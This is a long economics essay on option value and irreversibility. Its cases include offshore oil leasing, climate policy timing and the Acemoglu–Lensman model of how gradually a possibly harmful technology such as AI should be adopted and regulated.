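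Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck measure the simpler guide to a decision, and the 2015 paper also recommends it for applied work. If that measure is zero, the decision-maker can use the ordinary rule and act now if the net present value is positive. Traeger finds quasi-option value more useful for explaining a decision, because it separates the value of the evidence from the loss caused by delay. This separation matters in public debates, where people often agree that waiting would bring evidence but disagree about how much would be lost by waiting.

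### Offshore oil

The US government holds a real option over the oil under the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed beyond the coastal states' waters. Every five years, the Department of the Interior draws up a programme of lease sales, at which companies bid for the right to drill. Livermore (2013), in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, praised the cost-benefit analysis the department used to decide what to sell as sophisticated, but argued that it treated each area as a now-or-never choice. The department weighed the value of the oil against production costs and the risk of environmental damage, but put no value on what it might learn by waiting, whether about oil prices, cheaper drilling methods or the harm that spills do.

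The government takes the irreversible step when it sells a lease, well before anyone pumps oil. The company then largely decides for itself whether and when to drill. It usually has five to ten years to start, and the government rarely cancels a lease and must pay compensation if it does. The company has bought an option of its own, so its bid will include some payment for that flexibility. But Livermore saw no guarantee that even competitive bids would cover the value of the option the public gives up.

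He proposed that the department count the lost value of delay as a cost when it decides whether to open an area, and that it raise the minimum price it accepts at auction for the same reason. He also claimed that leaving out option value nearly always leads to too much extraction, because a decision to preserve something is rarely irreversible. This is plausible for oil, which stays in the ground until someone drills, but less so for protective measures that require heavy spending at the start.

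The Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group, took the argument to court, with Livermore as its advocate. It challenged the programme for 2012 to 2017, which planned twelve sales in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the group in *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015). The judges agreed that there is "a tangible present economic benefit to delaying the decision to drill", but held that the department did not have to quantify that benefit. The department had considered the benefits of delay in words, and partly for that reason had scheduled the sales in the Arctic's Chukchi and Beaufort seas for late in the programme.

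The group's main difficulty was that it could not point to an established method, and it admitted that nobody in the petroleum industry routinely calculated the value of learning about environmental damage. To calculate it, the department would have had to forecast progress in drilling, shipping, ocean science and alternative energy, and the court quoted Livermore's own article on how much data that would take. The D.C. Circuit called its holding narrow and suggested that refusing to calculate the value might be irrational once the method was well established. Livermore later wrote in The Conversation that, even though the court upheld the leasing plan, he took some comfort from its rejection of now-or-never reasoning.

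Congress has since taken away much of the department's freedom to postpone lease sales, even though the department might still learn a great deal by waiting. A law of July 2025 requires at least 30 more lease sales in the Gulf by 2040, including at least two a year from 2026 to 2039 (*Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior*, D.C. Circuit, 2025).

### Options that lapse or go to rivals

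A decision-maker who cannot wait has no option value to protect. If the right to build the widget factory expired tonight, the firm should build, because the choice would be between 600 and nothing. Patents and mineral leases expire, and Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less to a decision as the time left for delay shortens.

An option also loses value if someone else can take the opportunity first. Suppose the market has room for only one widget factory, and a rival may build one during the year our firm spends waiting. If the chance of this is p whether the price rises or falls, waiting is worth 773 × (1 − p), and the firm should build now if p is above about 22 percent. But a rival is more likely to build when the price rises, which is the only case in which the firm's option pays anything. If the rival would build only in that case, waiting would be the worse choice if the overall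 chance of losing the market were above about 11 percent.

In the continuous-time model, competition can be represented as a higher payout rate, because rivals that expand while the firm waits reduce the expected growth in the project's value. With volatility at 20 percent, doubling that rate from 4 to 8 percent lowers the hurdle from 2 to about 1.4 times the cost. At very high rates the hurdle approaches the cost itself, as it would if the firm had to invest now or never.

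## When the protective measure is itself hard to undo

In the valley example, protecting the land was the reversible choice, but in climate policy, both spending to cut emissions and the damage done by delay may be irreversible. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) cites an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years.

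*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes how a society that expects to learn more has reasons both to emit less now and to invest less in abatement (cutting emissions), since the equipment may prove unnecessary. It cannot do both, because cutting emissions requires that equipment.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, treated only the damage as irreversible. They had in mind lakes polluted by sewage, where trout may not return even after the water is clean because another species has replaced them. They argued that a government that controls pollution and later learns the lake was never in danger can always resume polluting. It can, but it will still have paid for the treatment plant. Their argument is strongest where the plant costs little compared with the value of the trout that would be lost.

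### Acting now or in ten years

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example of the conflict. A government can spend $2 billion to permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant decays at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, that figure will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal odds, and then stay there.

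Ending the emissions today is worth $2.5 billion on average, $0.5 billion more than it costs. If the government waits, it will adopt the policy only if the damage rises, in which case the policy will be worth $3.75 billion, $1.75 billion more than it costs. An even chance of that gain in ten years is worth about $0.59 billion today, so the government should wait, even though pollution will continue in the meantime.

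The decision changes with the assumptions, as follows (in billions of dollars).

| Case | Benefit if damage falls | Benefit if damage rises | Net value of acting now | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Pollutant decays at 1 percent a year | 1.50 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 a ton | 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Whole cost recoverable after ten years | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

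Greater uncertainty about the damage favours waiting here, because the lower the damage might fall, the more a government that acted early would regret having spent the $2 billion. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the counterpart of Bernanke's rule for investors.

Pindyck also considers a policy whose cost the government can partly recover by reversing it. With his original numbers, acting now becomes the better choice if the government can recover more than about three-quarters of the cost.

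Slower decay also favours acting now, because the pollutant does damage for longer. Ending the emissions is then worth $3 billion on average instead of $2.5 billion. The increase isn't option value, because the government can still choose between the same two policies in ten years. Pommeret and Prieur (2009) observe in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that irreversible damage creates no option value in Pindyck's models. Permanent damage is always a reason to act earlier, because there is more of it, but the irreversibility effect adds a further reason only if the damage removes a choice that somebody would later want to make.

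### Epstein's condition

A general test for whether learning should make people do more or less today comes from Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Let x be today's action and y the later one. Let z be the unknown state of the world, and let π be the list of probabilities that the decision-maker gives to the possible states when she chooses y. The best she can then expect is

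J(x, π) = max over y of Σ πᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ),

where U is her total payoff. The test concerns J_x, the derivative of J with respect to x, which measures how much a little more of today's action is worth to someone who will later hold the beliefs π. Epstein proved that, at the best choice of x:

- if J_x is convex in π, the prospect of better evidence raises the best x today;
- if J_x is concave in π, it lowers the best x;
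- if J_x is neither, it can do either, depending on the evidence and the prior.

The proof again uses Jensen's inequality. The possible posteriors average to the prior, and better evidence spreads them further apart without changing that average. If J_x is convex, this spread raises the average value of an extra unit of x, so the decision-maker should choose more x.

A planner can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. The last hectare of farmland she keeps has extra value later only if she then wants that much farmland. If she doesn't, she will pave it and will have lost nothing by waiting. The extra value is therefore zero for some beliefs and rises in a straight line for others. Because it is convex in her beliefs, learning is a reason to keep more farmland, as the irreversibility effect implies.

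The effect can fail in Epstein's next case, although the decision looks just as irreversible. Someone divides her wealth between three periods and will learn more about the return on her savings before her second decision. She may save less now, even though she cannot get back what she spends, because better information will let her invest more wisely. She can therefore expect to be better off later and has less need to save.

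Which motive is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast extra money loses its worth to her as she gets richer. If it is 1, doubling her wealth halves the worth of another dollar, and if it is 2, doubling her wealth cuts that worth to a quarter. If her relative risk aversion is constant, the prospect of learning makes her save more when it is below 1, less when it is above 1, and the same amount when it is exactly 1.

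Expecting to learn more can also justify a larger irreversible investment. In another of Epstein's cases, a firm orders its machinery before it learns the price of its product and hires its workers afterwards. Salanié and Treich (2009) show in *Option Value and Flexibility* that, for two standard descriptions of how machinery and labour combine, the firm should buy more machinery if it expects to learn the price before hiring. With more machinery, it can take fuller advantage of a high price by hiring more workers.

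### Why learning can raise emissions

The same can happen in climate policy. Suppose two generations emit a gas that never leaves the air. Another unit of emissions is worth $60 to a generation, less $1 for each unit it has already emitted, so without any policy each generation would emit 60 units. If S units are in the air at the end, one more does kS dollars of damage, where k is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

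If nobody will learn k, each generation should act on k's expected value of 1 and emit 20 units. Total emissions are then 40 units, so the last unit is worth 40 dollars and does 40 dollars of expected damage.

Suppose that scientists will discover k before the second generation decides. The first generation should emit 30 units. If k is 0, the second generation will emit 60 units harmlessly. If k is 2, it will emit nothing, and the last of the first generation's 30 units will do 60 dollars of damage. Averaged over the two cases, that last unit does 30 dollars of damage, which equals what it was worth.

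Although the gas is permanent, the prospect of learning has raised today's emissions by half, because the first generation can rely on the second to stop emitting if the danger proves real, and each unit of gas does less damage when there is less already in the air.

This reasoning breaks down if the second generation has little left to cut, and learning can then favour restraint today. Suppose clean energy has become cheap by then, so the second generation's first unit of emissions is worth only 30 dollars, and k will be either 0.5 or 1.5. Without learning, the first generation should emit 30 units and the second none. With learning, the first should emit about 28.7 units. If the news is bad, the second generation would like to take gas out of the air but cannot. If the news is good, it will emit some more, so the gas already there will do more harm than it would have otherwise.

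Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so the test cannot give a general answer. In the example above, the marginal damage is a concave function of the expected k as long as the second generation can adjust its emissions. The curve turns sharply upwards where that generation's emissions reach zero, so as a whole it is neither concave nor convex.

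Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect, then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of global warming. For most of the parameter values they tried, the prospect of better information about damage lowered the best level of current abatement. But the direction of this effect depends on the shapes of the benefit and damage curves as well as on the facts about climate. Salanié and Treich confirm that learning raises current emissions if benefits and damage are quadratic, as in the example. Learning has no effect on current emissions with suitably chosen logarithmic curves, and lowers them with certain square-root curves.

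### Which irreversibility is stronger

These results concern only the gas. Kolstad also included the equipment, in a two-period model in which people learn how much climate change will cost. In his model, the gas is irreversible because later emissions cannot be negative, and the equipment is irreversible because it wears out slowly. According to Pommeret and Prieur, the overall result depends on several parameters, including how fast the gas decays and how fast the equipment depreciates.

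In a second study the same year, Kolstad simulated a growing economy in which both emissions and investment in control equipment were irreversible. Pushing emissions below zero was never optimal in the simulation, however bad the news, so the permanence of the gas ruled out no useful choice. Only the equipment had an irreversibility effect, and the best plan was to control emissions less.

Narain and Fisher thought this result depended a good deal on Kolstad's definitions. They argued that a durable machine need not be a bad investment if its owner can convert it to another use. They called capital irreversible if nobody can turn it back into consumption, and the gas irreversible if it hardly decays and nobody can remove it. They also let the chance of a catastrophe rise with the amount of gas, so people could reduce the risk by emitting less.

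In their simulations, people divide a fixed income between consumption, which causes emissions, and abatement equipment. When the risk of catastrophe did not depend on emissions, making the equipment less reversible raised consumption by less than 1 percent in any period. Making the gas less reversible lowered consumption. When they made both less reversible, the gas had the larger effect. When people could reduce the risk by emitting less, making the equipment less reversible no longer affected consumption, and making the gas less reversible had a larger effect than before.

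The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because the "irreversible" gas in the simulations still decayed by 30 percent a period, against 50 percent for the reversible gas, and people could still convert half of the "irreversible" equipment. Other parameter values could have produced a different ranking. Slower decay also lowered consumption when people learned nothing, so at least part of the effect comes from the extra damage a longer-lasting gas does, not from lost flexibility. According to Pommeret and Prieur, the version Fisher and Narain published in 2003 reached the opposite numerical result, in line with Kolstad's.

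In Pommeret and Prieur's model, which has both irreversibilities, the best level of pollution depends on the price of the policy. If abatement is cheap, the best level is higher than it would be with no irreversibility, because the economy can rely on adopting the policy later. If abatement is expensive, that option is worth less, the permanence of the pollution matters more, and the best level is lower. It was lower with the numbers they thought realistic, so they concluded that a government that ignores irreversibility may pollute too much.

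### Attitudes to risk and gradual costs

In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked when the prospect of scientific progress justifies more precaution today. In their model, as Salanié and Treich present it, the first generation emits a and the second emits b. The second generation's consumption is b − x(a + b), where x is the unknown damage per unit of gas. The second generation can adjust its emissions freely, so learning can matter only because of attitudes to risk.

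The result resembles Epstein's for savings. If relative risk aversion is constant and below 1, the prospect of learning about x is a reason to emit less today. If risk aversion is constant and above 1, that prospect is a reason to emit more, because the second generation will use the information to make itself better off and so needs less protection. Economists often assume values of 1 or more, which would make scientific progress a reason for less precaution in this model. Under most other assumptions about risk aversion, the effect can go either way.

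Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, find that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but they agree that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. With constant relative risk aversion, more risk-averse people are also less willing to make such shifts, so this exception fits the results for savings and for emissions.

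The effect also depends on how economists represent irreversibility. The usual models rule out change in one direction, as with a forest that nobody can replant, and allow complete freedom in the other. Salanié and Treich replaced this strict limit with a cost that rises smoothly as the decision-maker moves further from the earlier choice. Even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest problem, learning could then favour either more or less cutting today, depending on how the curvature of the cost changes. Their version is closer to most real decisions, but an analyst would rarely know the cost curve in that much detail.

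### Watching for a trend

Evidence about pollution usually builds up year by year. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) model a government that watches the damage from pollution and chooses when to make a single, permanent and costly cut in emissions. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which the government at each moment either keeps watching or stops and adopts the policy.

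The damage per unit of pollution, X, fluctuates at random with volatility σ around a trend. The trend is either a rise of α a year or a fall of α a year, and the government does not know which. Damage might rise because warming reduces crop yields, for example, or fall because farmers find better methods. Let Πₜ be the probability that the government gives to a rising trend after t years. It updates this probability by the rule

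ln[Πₜ/(1 − Πₜ)] = ln[Π₀/(1 − Π₀)] + (2α/σ²) × [ln(Xₜ/X₀) + σ²t/2].

Suppose α is 2 percent, volatility is 10 percent and the government initially puts the probability of a rising trend at 0.5. If the damage per unit is 22 percent higher after ten years, that probability goes up to 0.73. If volatility were 20 percent, the same increase would raise it only to 0.60, because chance could more easily explain the increase.

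Basei and colleagues prove that the government should adopt the policy as soon as this probability reaches a threshold. If the damage per unit starts very high, the government should act at once unless it is almost sure the trend is downward. If the damage starts very low, the government will probably never act. If it starts between these levels, the government should watch and wait.

The threshold rises over time, which Basei and colleagues interpret as a growing reluctance to rush as evidence comes in. The updating rule suggests a simpler reason, which is that a government can hold the same belief at a later date only if the damage per unit is lower than it was. It then has less to gain from cutting emissions, so it needs to be surer of the trend before cutting them.

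The two kinds of uncertainty had opposite effects in their calculations. In the cases where the government eventually acts, greater volatility delayed the policy on average, as in the theory of investment. A larger α, which makes the two possible trends more different, brought the policy forward on average, partly because the evidence becomes clear sooner. But a larger α also raises the expected damage. With even odds, the expected damage per unit in 50 years is 1.13 times today's if α is 1 percent and 1.54 times today's if α is 2 percent, so the result does not show that uncertainty about the trend is in itself a reason to act sooner.

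### Comparing the two irreversibilities

A rough rule brings the two irreversibilities together. Suppose a government can take a protective measure now or wait until it learns whether a danger is real, and the probability that it is real is p. If the government acts now and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it will reverse the measure and lose S, the part of the cost it cannot recover. If it waits and the danger turns out to be real, it will take the measure then, but the delay will have done lasting harm worth D. Leaving aside interest, it should act now if

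p × D > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > S/(S + D).

Suppose the measure costs 100 and the government could recover 75 of that, so S is 25. Suppose also that waiting would do 120 of permanent harm if the danger is real, so D is 120. The government should then act now if the probability of danger is above 17 percent. If it could recover nothing, S would be 100 and the threshold would be 45 percent. If it could recover 75 but could also repair half of the harm at a cost of 10, D would be 70 and the threshold would be 26 percent. The decision depends on the size of the harm, its probability and the cost of reversing each mistake, so showing that one of the two steps is irreversible does not settle it.

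D is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm caused by the government's waiting, not all the harm the danger could do. If a government waits ten years to control a pollutant, D is the damage from ten years' emissions, unless those emissions set off something larger, for example by crossing a threshold nobody could locate in advance. For greenhouse gases, D also depends on how cheaply later generations can remove them from the air.

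S depends partly on how the government designs the measure. Pindyck notes that the cost is partly recoverable if it is a stream of payments the government can stop, and a yearly payment is easier to stop than a finished plant is to sell. He adds that firms and consumers will put off some of their own investments if they think the government may reverse the policy. These delays reduce the waste if the danger proves imaginary, but they also reduce protection in the meantime, which increases the harm if the danger proves real. The calculation also assumes that the government would reverse the measure after good news. If it kept an unnecessary measure in force, S would also include the continuing cost.

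## How fast to adopt a technology that may prove harmful

A government can also protect people by letting a new technology spread gradually, so that fewer activities depend on it if it proves harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) used a model to work out how gradually AI should spread. They present the model as a first attempt and warn that its conclusions depend on its assumptions.

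### When a sector should switch

The economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. The quality of the old technology, Q_O, grows at rate g_O, and the quality of the new one, Q_N, grows at a faster rate, g_N. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α (alpha) measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

The new technology may also bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but if it does, it arrives at a random time, after 1/λ years on average. From then on, each sector using the new technology does damage of δQ_N a year, so a more capable technology does more damage. Each of these sectors also has a probability η (eta) of being unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots from classrooms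 even after discovering that they harm learning. The main version of the model assumes that the damage is at least as large as the sector's output, so every sector that can switch back should do so.

Let μ (mu) be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has arrived yet. It changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe, so μ falls. It falls slowly when it is close to 0 or 1, because people are then already nearly certain.

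A planner who cares about society as a whole should let a sector use the new technology if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)],

where ρ (rho) is the discount rate. The left-hand side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector then gets stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, in present value. It loses everything it would have produced with the old technology, and it does more damage each year than its new output is worth.

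The rule suggests that the planner holds back because bad news might come this year, as in Bernanke's rule for investors, and that she lets more sectors switch later because the risk falls. Acemoglu and Lensman give a slightly different explanation, that gradual adoption is best because it "enables greater learning". But society learns at the same speed however many sectors switch, and only today's value of μ enters the rule. The planner would make the same choice today if she knew that the risk would never fall, because a sector can switch back freely until the disaster arrives.

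### An illustration

Acemoglu and Lensman chose a discount rate of 4 percent and a growth rate of 2 percent for the old technology. They set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to cover lesser misuses. A disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Damage is uniformly distributed across sectors between one and five times output. The two technologies start equally good, and α is 1.

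Under the adoption rule, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the new technology, 0.6-point advantage | Sectors using the new technology, 1.8-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
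| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The 78 percent for year 40 comes from the following steps.

- After 40 years without a disaster, μ is 0.0327. Multiplying by λ (0.05) and η (0.5) gives a chance of about 0.00082 a year that a disaster arrives and leaves a given sector stuck.
- The new technology is now 27 percent better than the old one. If its output is 1, the old technology's output is 0.787, so using the new one gains 0.213 a year.
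- The gain justifies the risk if a stuck sector would lose less than 0.213/0.00082, or about 261.
- A stuck sector loses 0.787/0.02 = 39 from giving up the old technology, plus (δ − 1)/0.014 from the damage. The total is below 261 if δ is below 4.1.
- Since δ ranges evenly from 1 to 5, about 3.1/4, or 78 percent, of sectors should be using the new technology.

Most of this adoption is due to the falling probability. If μ were still 20 percent in year 40, only about 1 percent of sectors should have switched. The timing also depends on how soon a real disaster would become apparent. For the slower-growing technology, reducing that average wait from 20 years to five would shorten the time to full adoption from 43 years to about 21.

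Adoption speeds up over time in this example because sectors differ in how much damage the technology could do in them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), sectors differ instead in how useful the technology is to them, and learning then tends to make adoption slow down. The published article corrects the general condition for adoption to speed up, which their 2023 working paper had reversed.

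### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

By year 40, the faster-growing technology is more than twice as productive as the old one, yet only 30 percent of sectors should be using it, because the damage grows along with the technology. A stuck sector's net damage rises at the rate g_N forever, so its present value is the current yearly amount divided by ρ − g_N. For the slower-growing technology, that difference is 1.4 percentage points, so one unit of current yearly damage has a present value of 71. For the faster-growing one, the difference is 0.2 points and the present value is 500.

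Delay also matters less when growth is fast. If benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, distant years count nearly as much as today, so losing a few early years makes little difference to the total. As the growth rate g_N approaches the discount rate ρ, the best level of adoption falls to zero. If g_N reached ρ, the total would be infinite and the planner could not use the model to rank plans.

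The result is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two rates. With a discount rate of 5 percent instead of 4, the order reverses, and the adoption rule gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower-growing technology and 32 years for the faster-growing one.

The result also depends on the assumed growth advantage. In *Regulating AI*, Furman cites estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. At the original discount rate, full adoption would take about 65 years with an advantage of 0.1 points, 43 years with 0.6 and 41 years with 1. Within that range, faster growth still brings full adoption forward. The paradox appears only with more optimistic forecasts, such as the 1.8 points in the illustration.

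It also disappears if the damage does not grow with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth then favours more adoption, and that adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also favours more adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They argue that most dangers of AI increase with its capabilities, which is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation but less so for harm to students who stop doing their own work.

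### Why firms switch too soon

A firm follows the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it bears itself, γ (gamma), instead of the full damage, δ. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, γ is the square root of δ, so a sector that would do damage equal to four times its output bears only half of that damage. With the slower-growing technology, 92 percent of sectors would have switched by year 30, compared with 29 percent under the planner. Full adoption would take about 31 years instead of 43.

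Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Using AI to spread disinformation might be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. The sectors that do the most damage to society should adopt the technology last, but they will adopt it first if they bear the least of that damage themselves.

A government could correct both mistakes with a yearly tax on using the new technology, set separately for each sector at

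τ = μλη × (δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

In the sector with damage of four times its output in year 30, switching would raise output by an amount equal to 16 percent of what the sector would produce with the new technology. The sector's own expected loss is 15 percent, so it would switch without a tax, but society's expected loss is 34 percent. A tax of 19 percent covers the part of the expected loss that the firm ignores and keeps the sector on the old technology. The tax should eventually fall to zero if λ is greater than g_N, because the probability of a disaster then falls faster than the possible damage grows.

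Governments may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector. A single tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, so it works perfectly only if the sectors that do more damage to society also bear more of it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox". The term usually means a supervised trial, but here it means that sectors below a certain level of damage may choose freely, while the rest must keep the old technology until a set date. They prove that if firms bear only part of the damage, some version of this policy always improves on leaving them alone. The date may still be too late for some restricted sectors and too early for others. Combining the sandbox with a tax generally works better than either policy alone.

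Acemoglu and Lensman leave aside taxes that firms would pay only after a disaster. Such taxes would have much the same effect in theory, but firms might not believe they would be collected, since by then collecting them would no longer change which technology firms use. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, however, finds that making firms liable for harm works better in many cases than restricting them in advance. Liability is less promising for the disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where the damage each year may be several times a firm's output and few firms could pay for it.

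### When firms know more than the regulator

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms and the planner have the same beliefs about the danger. In practice, a developer probably knows more about its technology than a regulator does, and may have little reason to share that knowledge honestly. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for the policy that gives society the best result in the worst case, whatever the firm may be learning in private. One such policy is a fixed tax on risky research, together with a hard limit on how much each firm may do. Because the tax doesn't rise with each experiment, it gives the firm no reason to hide bad news and continue the research, or to stop while the news is good.

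*Technology Speed Limits* extends this approach to a technology that spreads over time. In that setting, the regulator does best by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may go more slowly. Because it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, it will hold back only when its private information is worrying enough that holding back is better for society too. Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is also the only one the regulator has no reason to abandon halfway.

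Developers bear some of the risk themselves, so they have a reason to be cautious even without regulation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two competing firms would slow down purely for profit. In its model, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, so each has something to lose by racing. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down under a wider range of conditions.

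*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the gap between private and social caution in a race between two developers. Let I be the cost of deploying a very advanced AI system, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss to each developer if it is not. A planner should allow deployment only if the system's value is above

[I + 2(1 − π)D]/π.

Suppose I is $10 billion, D is $100 billion and π is 0.9. The planner's threshold is then about $33 billion. A developer that counted only its own loss would have a threshold of about $22 billion, and the fear of losing the race would lower it further. Even the planner's threshold is too low for society as a whole, because it includes only the two developers' losses.

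Similar pressures exist between countries. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a rival nation might develop more dangerous AI during a slowdown. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner has no rivals, so the model leaves out this risk of delay.

### Risk aversion and learning

The model's planner is risk-neutral and treats a dollar of damage as exactly cancelling a dollar of output. This is a strong assumption when the damage can be five times a sector's output. If enough sectors got stuck, total damage would exceed everything the economy produced. A risk-averse planner would give much more weight to that outcome and less to making a rich society richer, and would therefore favour slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion and the form of the damage strongly affect the choice, citing Charles Jones, who weighs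 growth against the risk of human extinction.

A more serious difficulty is that learning in the model does not depend on use. With the slower-growing technology, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, yet the planner grows more confident as those years pass without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems reasonable for weaknesses that researchers can find in a laboratory, but not for harms that appear only when millions of people rely on a system.

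If nobody learned anything until the technology was in use, μ would stay at 20 percent, and a planner who did not experiment would wait about 37 years before letting the first sector switch. She would do better to try the technology in a few sectors first, an approach Acemoglu and Lensman suggest for future research. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) goes further and argues that learning through use generally favours faster adoption.

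Delay can also reduce the danger itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster is either coming or not, and waiting only helps people find out which. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that can use a delay for safety research. Because computing power keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. In Gan's main scenario, this kind of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' AI services. This result depends on safety research being productive enough to meet the limits on both risk and delay. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and the numbers come from one forecasting group's judgments.

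### How fast businesses are adopting AI

Actual adoption looks much faster than the model recommends. In US Census Bureau surveys cited in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives averages for the broader question in October 2026, ranging from 21 percent of firms with five to nine employees to 41 percent of those with 250 or more.

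Other measures of AI adoption are higher. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in an index based on corporate spending were paying for AI in September 2026. The information industry has led since 2023, with finance and insurance close behind. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no mention of AI adoption at 18 percent of S&P 500 companies.

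These figures are not directly comparable with the model, in which a sector that adopts the new technology replaces its whole method of production. Most businesses have changed far less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

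A firm that uses AI this lightly could probably stop easily, so the model's assumption that half of all sectors would be unable to stop using it is too pessimistic for now. If only one sector in ten would be unable to stop, the first sector should switch to AI after about six years, and full adoption should take about 22 years. That share is likely to rise as firms reorganize their work around AI and lose the staff who know how to work without it.

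## When evidence comes only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a planner learns about a technology's dangers just by waiting. If evidence comes only from use, she learns nothing by waiting. Environmental economists argued about this possibility in the 1980s.

### Freeman's objection

The standard model of quasi-option value makes the same assumption about land. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, considered an agency that can learn only by developing, and Miller and Lad made the same point independently that year. An offshore oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the seabed holds enough oil to be worth extracting.

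In the earlier example, developing the tract yields 5 now and 40 later, for a total of 45, while preserving it will turn out to be worth 100 with probability 0.3 and 10 otherwise. Preserving the tract was worth 58 when biologists could supply the evidence, but preserving all of it is worth only 40 if the evidence can come only from development. An agency that cannot divide the tract should therefore develop it now.

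An agency that can divide the tract has a better plan. Suppose that clearing a tenth of it reveals what the rest is worth, and that all values are proportional to area. The cleared tenth yields 4.5 and the other nine-tenths are worth 0.9 × 58 = 52.2, for a total of 56.7. Freeman assumed that any amount of development reveals everything. Under that assumption, the agency should never leave the whole tract alone, but it may need to clear only a very small part.

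In their 1985 reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann agreed that his case, which they called "dependent learning," strengthens the argument for some development. They then asked two factual questions: whether development is the only source of the evidence, and how much development is needed to produce it. They thought development usually isn't the only source because, much as Fisher and Krutilla had argued, people find out what wild land is worth by studying it rather than clearing it. A plan to develop the land may prompt that research, but people can do the research without carrying out the plan.

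The second question can matter just as much. Suppose the chance of getting an answer equals the share of the tract the agency clears, so clearing a tenth gives only a 10 percent chance. The best plan is then to clear 64 percent of the tract, which is worth about 47. Only the amount of evidence per hectare has changed from the previous case.

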